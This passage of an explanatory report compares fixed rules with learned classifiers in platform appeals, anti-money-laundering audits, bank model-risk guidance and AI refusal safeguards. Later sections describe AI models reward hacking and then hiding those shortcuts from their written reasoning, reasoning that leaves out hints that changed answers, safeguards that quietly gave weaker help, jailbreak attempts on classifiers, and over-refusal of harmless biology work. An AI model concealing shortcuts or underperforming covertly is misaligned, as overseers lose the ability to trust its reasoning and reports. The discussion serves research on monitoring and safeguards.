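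Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who go this far probably have unusually strong or contentious cases, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary removals. The Commission's figures for both kinds of appeal do not separate automated decisions from human ones, or fixed rules from classifiers.

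Appeals can still make up for some of what standard wording leaves out. Platforms must not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The chef's knife seller can point out that it is a kitchen tool without knowing what triggered the removal, and a reviewer can restore the post without understanding the classifier. But the seller won't know how to word the next advertisement to avoid another removal.

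## Bank audits and money-laundering controls

Unlike the seller of the chef's knife, who received a statement of reasons, a bank customer suspected of money laundering normally hears nothing, because a bank may not tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities. Instead, the bank's auditors and its supervisors' examiners ask for reasons. They can study the control itself and ask about thousands of decisions at once, so they could in principle favour whichever control catches the most crime.

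### From an alert to a report

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money, and banks look for it through *transaction monitoring*. Most begin with fixed rules, which they call scenarios. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rule, which flags a customer who makes more than a certain number of payments to new payees within a certain number of days. A match raises an alert. An analyst then studies the customer's transactions and either closes the alert or passes it on for a fuller investigation. If the suspicion remains after that, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. An alert can lead the bank to stop a payment or close an account, though it is not itself a refusal.

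*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) cites one estimate that 95–98% of the alerts from fixed rules are false, and another that law enforcement investigates only 10% of the reports banks file. On these figures, 10,000 alerts would produce 200 to 500 reports and 20 to 50 investigations.

A "false" alert is usually one that an analyst closed, since banks rarely learn whether a customer was laundering money. The percentage of false alerts also leaves out launderers who never trigger an alert, so a bank could improve it by raising its thresholds.

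### Whether a control ran and whether it worked

Auditors want a control's logic in writing, the same result when they rerun it, and evidence that it ran as designed. Suppose a bank's rule raises an alert whenever a customer deposits more than 10,000 euros in cash. An auditor reads the rule, runs it on last quarter's deposits and gets the same 400 alerts as the bank. The auditor also confirms from the logs that the rule ran every day and finds an analyst's comment on every closed alert, so the rule meets all three requirements.

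Having tested whether the control operated, the auditor next tests whether it caught suspicious customers. Analysts reported 12 of the 400 customers who triggered the rule. Another 20,000 deposited cash without triggering it, and some may have stayed under the limit on purpose. The auditor asks analysts to examine 500 of these 20,000, picked at random, and they find five they would have reported. If the same 1% holds for all 20,000, the rule missed about 200 suspicious customers and caught about 6% of the total. Five cases allow only a rough estimate, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 465. Even if it was 65, the rule caught fewer than one in six suspicious customers.

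Testing whether the rule worked took 500 extra investigations and produced an embarrassing result. An auditor who checks only that the control operated avoids that work, and a fixed rule almost always passes such a check.

A frozen classifier can also pass an audit, but a model that keeps learning is harder to audit. In American Banker's *When AI suspects money laundering, banks struggle to explain why*, one consultant describes a dispute over whether banks should validate such a model once or every time it changes, and says that individual examiners differ. Another recalls that rule-based systems clearly logged which rules had been triggered, but says that banks with hundreds of rules struggle to keep them up to date.

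### Auditors ask about closed alerts

Gerlings and Constantiou studied one European bank that was adding a learned model to its rules. They drew on 23 interviews with people who developed, validated or worked with the system, held from August 2020 to August 2021. The bank kept its 70 to 100 rules. A *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, then gave each alert from some of the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100.

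In one version, the model automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. The investigators welcomed this and showed no particular distrust of the model. The closures were harder to justify to internal auditors and the financial supervisor, who pick sample customers and may ask why the bank closed a particular alert. Investigators write a comment explaining each closure, but the model left only a score, and one of the bank's data scientists doubted that anyone could say "it closed because of this and that". A dedicated team had to check the model's closures.

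In the other version, the model only ranked the alerts. Investigators decided what to do with them and could give auditors their own reasons. But one investigator admitted that seeing a high priority had quite an influence on how they treated an alert, so the score may have partly shaped the written reasons.

A bank needs less explanation from a model that raises alerts than from one that closes them. When a model raises an alert, an analyst looks for evidence and records what they find. When a model closes an alert, no analyst reviews it, so the model's score is the only reason on file. This is awkward for banks because a learned model could save them the most work by closing false alerts.

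### What bankers and supervisors said

Dutch banks used complex models in money-laundering control despite the need for explanations. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 employees of three large banks and two supervisory authorities in 13 interviews. One bank ran several learned models alongside its rules and reported fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. The models also gave analysts more information about an alert than the rules did, such as which features had mattered most. One supervisory authority said it did not require any particular technique, provided that the bank could explain its system.

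The researchers found the opposite in the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The law required these models to be traceable and replicable, and banks had to run a new model in the background for at least three years before getting it approved. One bank used logistic regression with 10 to 15 variables. Its staff thought more advanced AI might perform better, but the long approval process put them off. This is good evidence that demands for transparency can discourage the use of complex models. However, the bank kept an interpretable model rather than choosing a handwritten rule.

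Kuiper and colleagues also asked what supervisors need to know about a system. For money-laundering control, the supervisors considered all ten kinds of information on the researchers' list relevant. One bank thought they needed only four, which did not include the reasons for particular outcomes. A bank that misjudges what supervisors need could build a model they won't accept, which is a reason to keep a control that examiners already know. The study is small, and one of the researchers worked for the Dutch central bank, which may have made some bankers more guarded.

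Interviews in Ukraine in September and October 2022 give more support to the idea that banks prefer rules. Researchers spoke to seven managers of large banks, two from the central bank and three from software companies. The banks mostly used rules and simple algorithms to look for suspicious transactions. They feared fines and were wary of systems whose results they could not explain, but their main reason was that laws and official requirements changed often and their own staff could easily change a rule. One large bank issued new monitoring rules at least every two weeks. Russia's invasion had made such changes unusually frequent, and the list of people under sanctions changed every week, so banks elsewhere may need this flexibility less.

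### Rules and classifiers compared

The best published comparison from a working bank is by Zhang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC. They report what happened when a learned classifier replaced fixed rules for detecting *money mules*, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. The classifier uses 280 features of a customer's behaviour, such as whether payments have suddenly become more frequent. An analyst reviews every customer it flags before the bank acts.

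*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares rule-based and learned controls on 1.43 million simulated transactions, where the researchers know which ones are laundering. Its fixed rule flags unusually large payments and payments between banks in different countries. The table combines both comparisons and includes some figures calculated from the published ones.

| Control | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts correct | Share of laundering caught |
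|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCBC's rules | 211 a month | About 129 | 61% | Unknown |
| OCBC's classifier | 302 a month | About 269 | 89% | Unknown |
| Rule on simulated data | About 150,000 | 525 | 0.35% | 31% |
| Classifier on simulated data | 72 | 64 | 89% | 4% |

With the classifier, OCBC's analysts confirmed about twice as many mules each month and had fewer than half as many false alerts to close. This is strong evidence that the classifier was better, but the two systems ran at different times, and there may have been more mules to find in the later period. The analysts may also have been more inclined to confirm an alert that came with a persuasive explanation. Only 39% of the alerts from OCBC's old rules were false, a much lower share than the usual estimates suggest.

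On the simulated data, the rule caught eight times as many laundering transactions as the classifier, but analysts would have to check about 286 of its alerts to find each one. The classifier missed 1,633 of the 1,697 laundering transactions because its threshold was so high. A fair test would give both controls the same number of alerts and count the laundering transactions each one found.

In a test at the Norwegian bank DNB, a learned model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). Before adopting such a model, a bank would want to know whether its rules had been catching the other 20%. If they had, the model would save a lot of work, but the bank might have to explain to an examiner why it no longer detected those cases.

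OCBC kept its classifier and explains its alerts using a version of SHAP designed for tree models, which calculates Shapley values exactly and so avoids the sampling errors described earlier. A language model then turns the ten most important features into a short account for the analyst, with instructions to mention nothing else. Analysts said this made alerts easier to review, but that does not show that every account is faithful to the classifier.

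### When a rule counts as a model

American supervisors ask banks to manage *model risk*, the danger of losses or bad decisions caused by a faulty or misused model. Much of this work is *validation*, where people with enough expertise and independence check a model's assumptions and performance. Whether a control needs validation can therefore depend on whether it counts as a model.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates.

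Ten years later, SR 21-8, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), applied this definition to money-laundering controls. Simple tools that flag transactions because of a single factor, such as cash above a certain value, were probably not models, but each bank could decide how to classify its systems. However they were classified, the statement advised banks to test the thresholds of any automated monitoring system regularly and have somebody independent check that it detected suspicious activity. The statement was not binding, but a legal commentary, Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, warned that a regulator could still find that untested monitoring broke the law, which requires a bank's system to be reasonably designed.

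SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced both documents on 17 April 2026. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" if no statistical, economic or financial theories underpin their design or use. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the regulators probably meant to reduce the number of systems the guidance covers. The guidance would not apply to the invented rule about cash deposits, but it would almost certainly cover a classifier like OCBC's.

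Because of the condition about theories, not every fixed rule is exempt. Suppose a bank analyses years of deposits to find the combination of amounts, countries and customer types that best separates suspicious customers from the rest, and writes the result as a set of rules. Those rules may count as a model because their design is based on statistics, while rules that an employee wrote from intuition would not. Like the EU AI Act's exemption for handwritten rules, this distinction gives a bank a reason not to learn from its data.

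For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, SR 26-2 suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models, though it does not use the word "explainability". It also recommends comparing a model's results with what happened. A bank could therefore validate an opaque classifier mainly by showing that it works, but this is difficult in money-laundering control because the true outcome often remains unknown.

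The exemption gives banks only limited relief. Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for not following SR 26-2, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of the law. The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have their own list of questions to ask about AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

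The withdrawal of SR 21-8 may matter more, because it removed the clearest advice that banks should test simple rules as well. Banks must still run a reasonably designed anti-money-laundering programme, and a 2026 proposal would put more weight on whether these programmes are effective.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. If an American bank copied OCBC's system, the guidance would cover the classifier but not the language model that explains its alerts. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

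In a later framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying these systems by the harm they could do, regardless of their sophistication. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners who applied the same principle to money-laundering controls would have no reason to exempt a weak rule from testing.

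### Why banks keep their rules

Banks have paid billions of dollars in fines for failures in money-laundering control, and fear of another fine could make them keep rules that examiners have accepted before. The fear is partly about explanations, but also that a better detector may find customers whom the bank should have reported years ago. Alessa's *Reducing False Positives With AI*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the American official John Hurley said banks should not be penalised for past gaps that AI uncovers. His remark suggests that officials think some banks are worried about this, and such a bank might avoid even a perfectly explainable classifier.

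American banks may be facing less risk of criticism from examiners. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. If fear of enforcement was the main obstacle to replacing their rules, banks are likely to replace them faster while those policies last.

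Old software and habits are another cause. Banks built their monitoring around rules, and Kuiper and colleagues heard that people had to stop thinking in thresholds and get used to probabilities. Bankers and supervisors at a joint session said adoption of complex AI in general was slow because it was unclear what regulators would allow, but also because traditional models were good enough for many purposes and complex ones were hard to maintain.

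Poor data may be an even greater obstacle. To train a classifier, a bank needs examples of customers who did and did not launder money, but it usually has only its analysts' past decisions. The analysts mostly saw customers the rules had flagged, so a classifier trained on their decisions learns little about the launderers the rules missed. OCBC partly avoided this problem by adding police seizure orders against customers' accounts to its training data.

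Fraud detection is a useful comparison here, as it was for lending, because banks often use the same technology against fraud and money laundering. American Banker reports that regulators don't typically require banks to explain their fraud models, since they see fraud detection as a way for banks to reduce their own losses. Banks have long used machine learning against fraud, while rules still dominate money-laundering control. Demands for explanations may have led banks to prefer rules, but the comparison can't separate this effect from that of better data on fraud. Fraud victims usually complain, which gives banks reliable examples to learn from, whereas nobody complains when a launderer's payment goes through.

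Money-laundering control provides the clearest evidence so far that audits give banks a reason to prefer fixed rules, but it doesn't show that banks act mainly for that reason. The Ukrainian managers come closest to describing a choice of rules over classifiers, and they put ease of change first. The Dutch banks and the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied added classifiers to their rules, and OCBC moved from rules to a classifier.

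A classifier does not always make up for weak rules. At the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, as in EleutherAI's screening of training data, the model received only cases that the rules had flagged, so it could not catch a launderer whom every rule had missed. The bank kept this order to stay within the level of risk it was willing to accept and to disrupt investigations as little as possible. One of the Dutch banks also had models that scored customers for suspicious behaviour and searched for unusual patterns, so it could find launderers whom its rules did not describe.

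## Refusals by AI models

People can ask an AI model about anything in ordinary language, and someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again within seconds. Fixed rules are most likely to be weaker than learned classifiers under these conditions. If AI companies moved towards word lists to meet a demand for reasons, people could lose a lot of protection.

### Four layers that can refuse a request

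Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. Such a refusal looks like any other reply, and the model generates any reason it includes. A separate classifier can block a request before the model answers, or stop the answer partway through. A company can also add fixed filters, such as a list of forbidden terms, and limit or close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

Companies combine these layers. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company uses safety training and input filters, and it adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy before each request that comes through other firms' software. The model has to interpret this reminder and may do so differently each time, so it is not a fixed rule in the sense used here. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards that work while the model is in use, action against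 accounts, and a programme of trusted access.

Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what users see when a classifier blocks a request. Classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 for four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, attempts to copy the model, and some work on building advanced language models. When a classifier blocks a request, the app normally passes it to a less capable model, shows a notice about the switch and labels the answer with that model's name. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses and they can edit the message. Notices may differ in the newer version, which Anthropic presents in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

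Software developers get slightly more detail. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the status is "refusal" whether a classifier blocks a request or the model itself refuses. If a classifier blocked the request, a separate field identifies it, which amounts to naming the norm the request broke.

A refusal that names the subject can still leave an honest user unsure what to change. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memories of the user, so text the user never typed can cause a block. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reports that a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling was switched to the weaker model at the start of nearly every session, even after typing only "Hello". The classifier may have been reacting to other material in the session. A word-list filter would have recorded which term it matched.

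Limits that don't depend on content, such as a subscriber's weekly allowance, are much easier to explain, but even a clear limit can block people it was not meant to block. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The reason was easy to understand, but American users also lost access, although the order covered only foreign nationals.

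### What Anthropic's classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are the best-documented learned safeguards. Their developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block, then generate examples from it and train a classifier on them. People with access to the constitution can read the rules but not how the classifier applies them to a particular message.

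*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a version on 5,000 conversations with Claude. This version increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They invited people to attack each system by trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and drew out at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

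| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack messages | Share of users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks them together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and a classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

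The second system checks each part of an answer alongside the request. This helps because an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own, and a word list would miss it.

The fourth system starts with a *linear probe*. While a language model produces an answer, it calculates large sets of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, a separate classifier checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

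final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the numbers it uses. It sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which needs more computation.

The probe needs the least computation of the four systems and is mathematically as simple as a credit scorecard, but its decisions are very hard to explain. In the example Cunningham and colleagues use to estimate how much computation a probe needs, it would draw on about 188,000 internal numbers for every word or fragment of a word. A loan applicant can understand "You lost 40 points for card balances," but someone whose question the system has blocked would learn nothing from the value of one of those numbers.

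The final system refused 0.05% of requests. This figure includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals on that traffic was at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the figure with the 0.38% from 2025, but the new design accounts for only part of the improvement, since their rebuilt version of the old design refused just 0.073%.

The evidence on attacks is also less clear than it appears in the table. If the fourth system had been no stronger than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If successes are independent, the chance of finding no more than one would still have been about 12%. Experts outside the main test also broke the third system with a method that worked across the questions, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

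An average refusal rate over all users also doesn't show which users are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. One refusal in 2,000 requests is hardly noticeable to most people, but a small group of biologists and chemists may receive most of the refusals.

Fable 5 made this problem much more visible. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and called this a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, it reported that the new version had cut switches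 to the weaker model in biology by about 85%. The company says the classifier still "generally" catches harmful requests, which leaves open whether it now misses more of them. The classifier also still blocks much professional work, such as drug design.

The cybersecurity classifier, by contrast, became stricter. The US order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the technique minor but trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new version also flags harmless programming requests more often.

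### Classifiers that follow a written policy

A newer kind of classifier seems to give reasons for its labels, which a probe cannot do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two language models that take a written policy and the content to be judged, write out their reasoning, and then give a label. Anyone can download and run them.

Suppose the Discord moderators from the first example used such a model and wrote the policy "Members may not sell animals, but they may ask for pet-sitters." The model could allow the request for a cat-sitter and explain that the member was looking for a service. If the moderators later decided to allow the sale of goldfish, they could add a sentence to the policy without retraining the model. Like a word list, a policy-reading classifier would then be quick to change and would provide reasons for its decisions.

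The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model performed about as well as GPT-5, a much more capable general model at the time, on two public collections of messages. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 82.9% and 79.3% for the safeguard model and 79.8% and 81.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than either safeguard model, and that the safeguard models can be slow and expensive to run. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI had devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

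OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for several uses, including those where "high-quality, explainable labels" matter more than speed. A deployer who followed this advice might choose a less accurate control because its decisions come with reasons. That would resemble substitution, but both controls would be learned models, and the loss of protection would probably be much smaller than with a word list.

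### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A model that refuses requests without following fixed rules can explain its refusals reliably only if its written reasoning reflects how it reached the decision. Research on language models in general gives reason to doubt that it does. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only a quarter of the time. The model is now old, but the result shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out what changed the answer.

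*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) examined the internal state of a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning, and concluded that the verdict was settled before the reasoning began. A small classifier that wrote no reasoning also performed about as well as a far larger one that did. If verdicts are typically settled this early, the written reasons are post-hoc explanations. They could still be correct, just as a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance can often say afterwards which features identified it, but a deployer would have to check.

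*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) finds that reasoning classifiers generally come without any analysis of whether their explanations are faithful. According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), most researchers still judge these classifiers mainly by their final decisions, without checking whether each decision follows from the stated reasons and the policy. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a system in which one part makes the decision and a separate part writes an explanation if an auditor wants one. This saves time, but the paper cautions that an explanation can be useful to reviewers without being faithful, and that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision.

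One advantage of policy-reading classifiers over most opaque models is that a deployer can test a stated reason by editing the policy. If the stated reason for blocking a message is the ban on selling animals, the moderators can delete that ban and run the message again. If the model still blocks it, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Even if a reason passes this test, a hidden factor such as the member's dialect may have played a part, as with other post-hoc explanations.

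### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

If companies reward models for giving reasons that look acceptable, the reasons may become less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. One training run included a penalty meant to discourage the model from earning good scores without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

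Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

To see what these figures could mean together, suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start and their number grew by 26%, as the signs of them did.

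| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled. Someone who judged the model only by how often it used suspicious terms would have thought its behaviour had greatly improved, when it had become worse. But the model would still have mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning would still have been worth reading.

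In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment with a similar result. After researchers penalised a model's reasoning for revealing tricks, the model used fewer tricks but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned them.

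The Google result comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerns shortcuts, not refusals. It does not show that a legal duty to explain refusals makes the explanations less honest. Such a duty does not itself train a company's classifier, but explanations could become less honest if the company trained the classifier to write ones that users accept or auditors approve. The classifier could then learn to leave out an embarrassing reason while still acting on it. Companies could reduce this risk by using auditors' judgements to evaluate explanations but not to train the model that writes them.

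Training may change a model's reasoning even when it targets only the final output. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small-scale experiments in which penalising models for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output also removed the mention from their reasoning. A company that corrected only the explanations it showed to users might therefore also change the reasoning it relied on for checking.

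Researchers disagree about how serious the problem will become. OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their written reasoning when asked to, which suggests they would also struggle to hide things in it. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at this than other models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as models grow more capable, partly because they can solve more problems without writing anything down. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are indirect. Still, a regulator that accepted written reasoning as sufficient proof today might have to revise that decision for later models.

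### The same reason reaches honest users and attackers

Suppose a nurse asks an AI model how a toxin harms the body and how it is made, and a classifier blocks the request. The most helpful message would be that the model can answer the first part but not the second. The nurse could then drop the second part and get the medical information. The same message would show somebody planning to make the toxin which part to disguise.

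Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to recognise requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The software developer Willison describes a "huge outcry" over this policy, which Anthropic had mentioned only in its technical documentation. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so users now see when it switches them to another model. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them strong would mean more false positives for a time.

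This is unusually direct evidence that disclosure can make a safety control worse. But Anthropic kept the learned classifier rather than switching to a fixed rule, and accepted that it would refuse harmless requests more often, so the added openness made the model less useful to honest users. The secret safeguard had a drawback too, because people could receive deliberately weakened help and believe it was the model's best.

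Companies have several ways to ease the dilemma:

| Approach | What an honest user gains | What an attacker gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general reason, such as "biology" | They know which subject caused the block | Little beyond the subject | It may not show what to change |
| A precise reason | They can reword the request | A guide to what to disguise | It helps both equally |
| An appeal | The company can correct a mistake | Little, if the reply stays general | It takes time |
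| Verified access | They meet fewer refusals | Little, unless they pass the check or take over an account | People must prove who they are |

Users who think Anthropic's classifiers have made a mistake can send feedback in its apps, and developers can submit an appeal form. Anthropic uses these reports to adjust the classifiers, which may help later users more than the person who complained. The automatic switch to a weaker model often helps that person sooner, since the weaker model can answer many of the requests that Fable 5 blocks.

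The same question about a virus can come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack, and the wording will not always show which. Anthropic therefore verifies some users, with one programme for people who defend computer systems and another for life scientists. Verified users get less restrictive safeguards, so they need fewer explanations of refusals. But such a programme is likely to suit a university laboratory better than a student or an amateur with no institution to vouch for them.

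Anthropic also makes trial and error more expensive. In biology and two other categories, it charges for requests that a classifier blocks before the model produces any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, according to the help article. Honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay, although Anthropic limits the charge to the categories with its lowest false positive rates.

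### Which laws require a reason

The laws discussed so far rarely seem to require reasons when an AI model declines to answer. Neither American constitutional due process nor the EU AI Act's right to an explanation covers a private company's ordinary chatbot. The GDPR could apply if a refusal affected someone seriously enough. Closing an account that a person needs for work might be serious enough, but refusing a single question usually would not be.

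The Digital Services Act is harder to apply because its duty to state reasons falls on hosting services, which store information that users provide. An assistant that declines to write something hasn't removed anything the user stored, so the duty probably does not cover the refusal. The duty is more likely to apply if a company lets users publish conversations or their own chatbots and then takes one down. It is less clear whether storing private conversations makes an assistant a hosting service, which could matter when the company suspends an account.

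Where the law does not require companies to explain refusals, it cannot directly push them towards fixed filters, though users, business customers and governments can still put pressure on them. When users of Fable 5 demanded openness, Anthropic introduced a visible notice, and when the US government demanded stronger protection, it retrained a classifier. In its public accounts of these safeguards, Anthropic attributes their design to the risk of misuse, the need to resist attacks and the wish to reduce false positives, and does not mention a legal duty to explain refusals.

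## How regulation could reward effective controls

Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifier stricter because the US government demanded better protection rather than better explanations. Regulators in other fields could also demand results. But they usually can't follow every detail of the models they oversee, and a regulator that has to judge a model with hundreds of inputs from a short summary may be tempted to ban such models.

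### When a ban on complex models pays

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when such a ban makes sense. Their theory has two players, such as a lender and its regulator. The lender builds a model to predict who will repay. The regulator also wants good predictions, but it cares about something the lender does not, such as similar approval rates across ethnic groups or fewer losses in a recession. It sees only a simple summary of how the model's scores depend on a few factors, and it has two options:

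- It can ban complex models. The lender must then use a short formula, which the regulator can read and control completely.
- It can allow complex models but set targets for the summary. The lender may then use any model whose summary meets the targets.

Under the second option, the lender does what the regulator wants on everything the summary covers and what it likes on everything else.

This example adapts one of theirs, with invented numbers. Loan applicants fall into four groups of equal size, based on whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The lender favors applicants with these credit lines because they usually repay, but the regulator worries that they will default in a recession.

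| Past default | Home credit line | Score the regulator wants | Score the lender wants | Best score using past defaults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 83 | 79 | 86 |
| No | Yes | 89 | 93 | 86 |
| Yes | No | 79 | 75 | 74 |
| Yes | Yes | 69 | 73 | 74 |

Suppose the regulator bans complex models and allows only one factor. The last column shows the best available model. Its scores are 3 points away from the regulator's for people without a default and 5 points away for people with one, so its average squared error is 17.

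Suppose the regulator allows the complex model and checks the average scores of people with and without a past default, since that factor explains most of the lender's scores. The averages are 74 and 86, which is what the regulator wants, so the lender passes without changing anything. Every score is still 4 points off, so the average squared error is 16, hardly better than under the ban.

The regulator could instead check the average scores of people with and without a credit line. It would find 83 and 77 where it wanted 79 and 81. The lender's easiest way to comply is to subtract 4 points from everyone with a credit line and add 4 to everyone else, which produces exactly the scores the regulator wants.

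Blattner and colleagues call the first check *agnostic*, because it describes the model's average behaviour, and the second *targeted*, because it examines the part of the model most likely to cause the feared harm. Let *f* be the lender's preferred model and *f\** the regulator's. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator than banning them if

smallest average of (*f* − *f\** − *summary*)² < smallest average of (*f\** − *simple model*)²

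The left side is the disagreement that remains after the best use of the summary. The right side is what the regulator loses by requiring a simple model. A ban is therefore better only if the two parties' aims differ greatly in ways the summary does not capture, or if a simple model loses little. If the lender's scores in the example were 8 points off instead of 4, the agnostic check would leave an error of 64 and the ban would be better, but the targeted check would still leave no error.

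### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tried this on the records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a boosted-tree model with 518 factors on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. The regulator wanted similar scores for minority and non-minority applicants, and could see a summary based on only five factors. The model approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

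| Model | Lead of non-minority applicants in approval rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic check | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted check | Almost none | 0.1031 |
| Five factors, as the lender prefers | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Five factors, as the regulator prefers | 1.0 points | 0.1142 |

The complex model with a targeted check was fairer and more accurate than either simple model, though the simple models also narrowed the gap considerably. The paper's introduction says that a simple model reduced the gap "by only 1.0" points, but the results show that it fell *to* 1.0 points.

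The agnostic summary mostly used records of past payment problems, which predict default. The targeted summary also used factors such as a person's average card limit, which are more indicative of the group that person belongs to.

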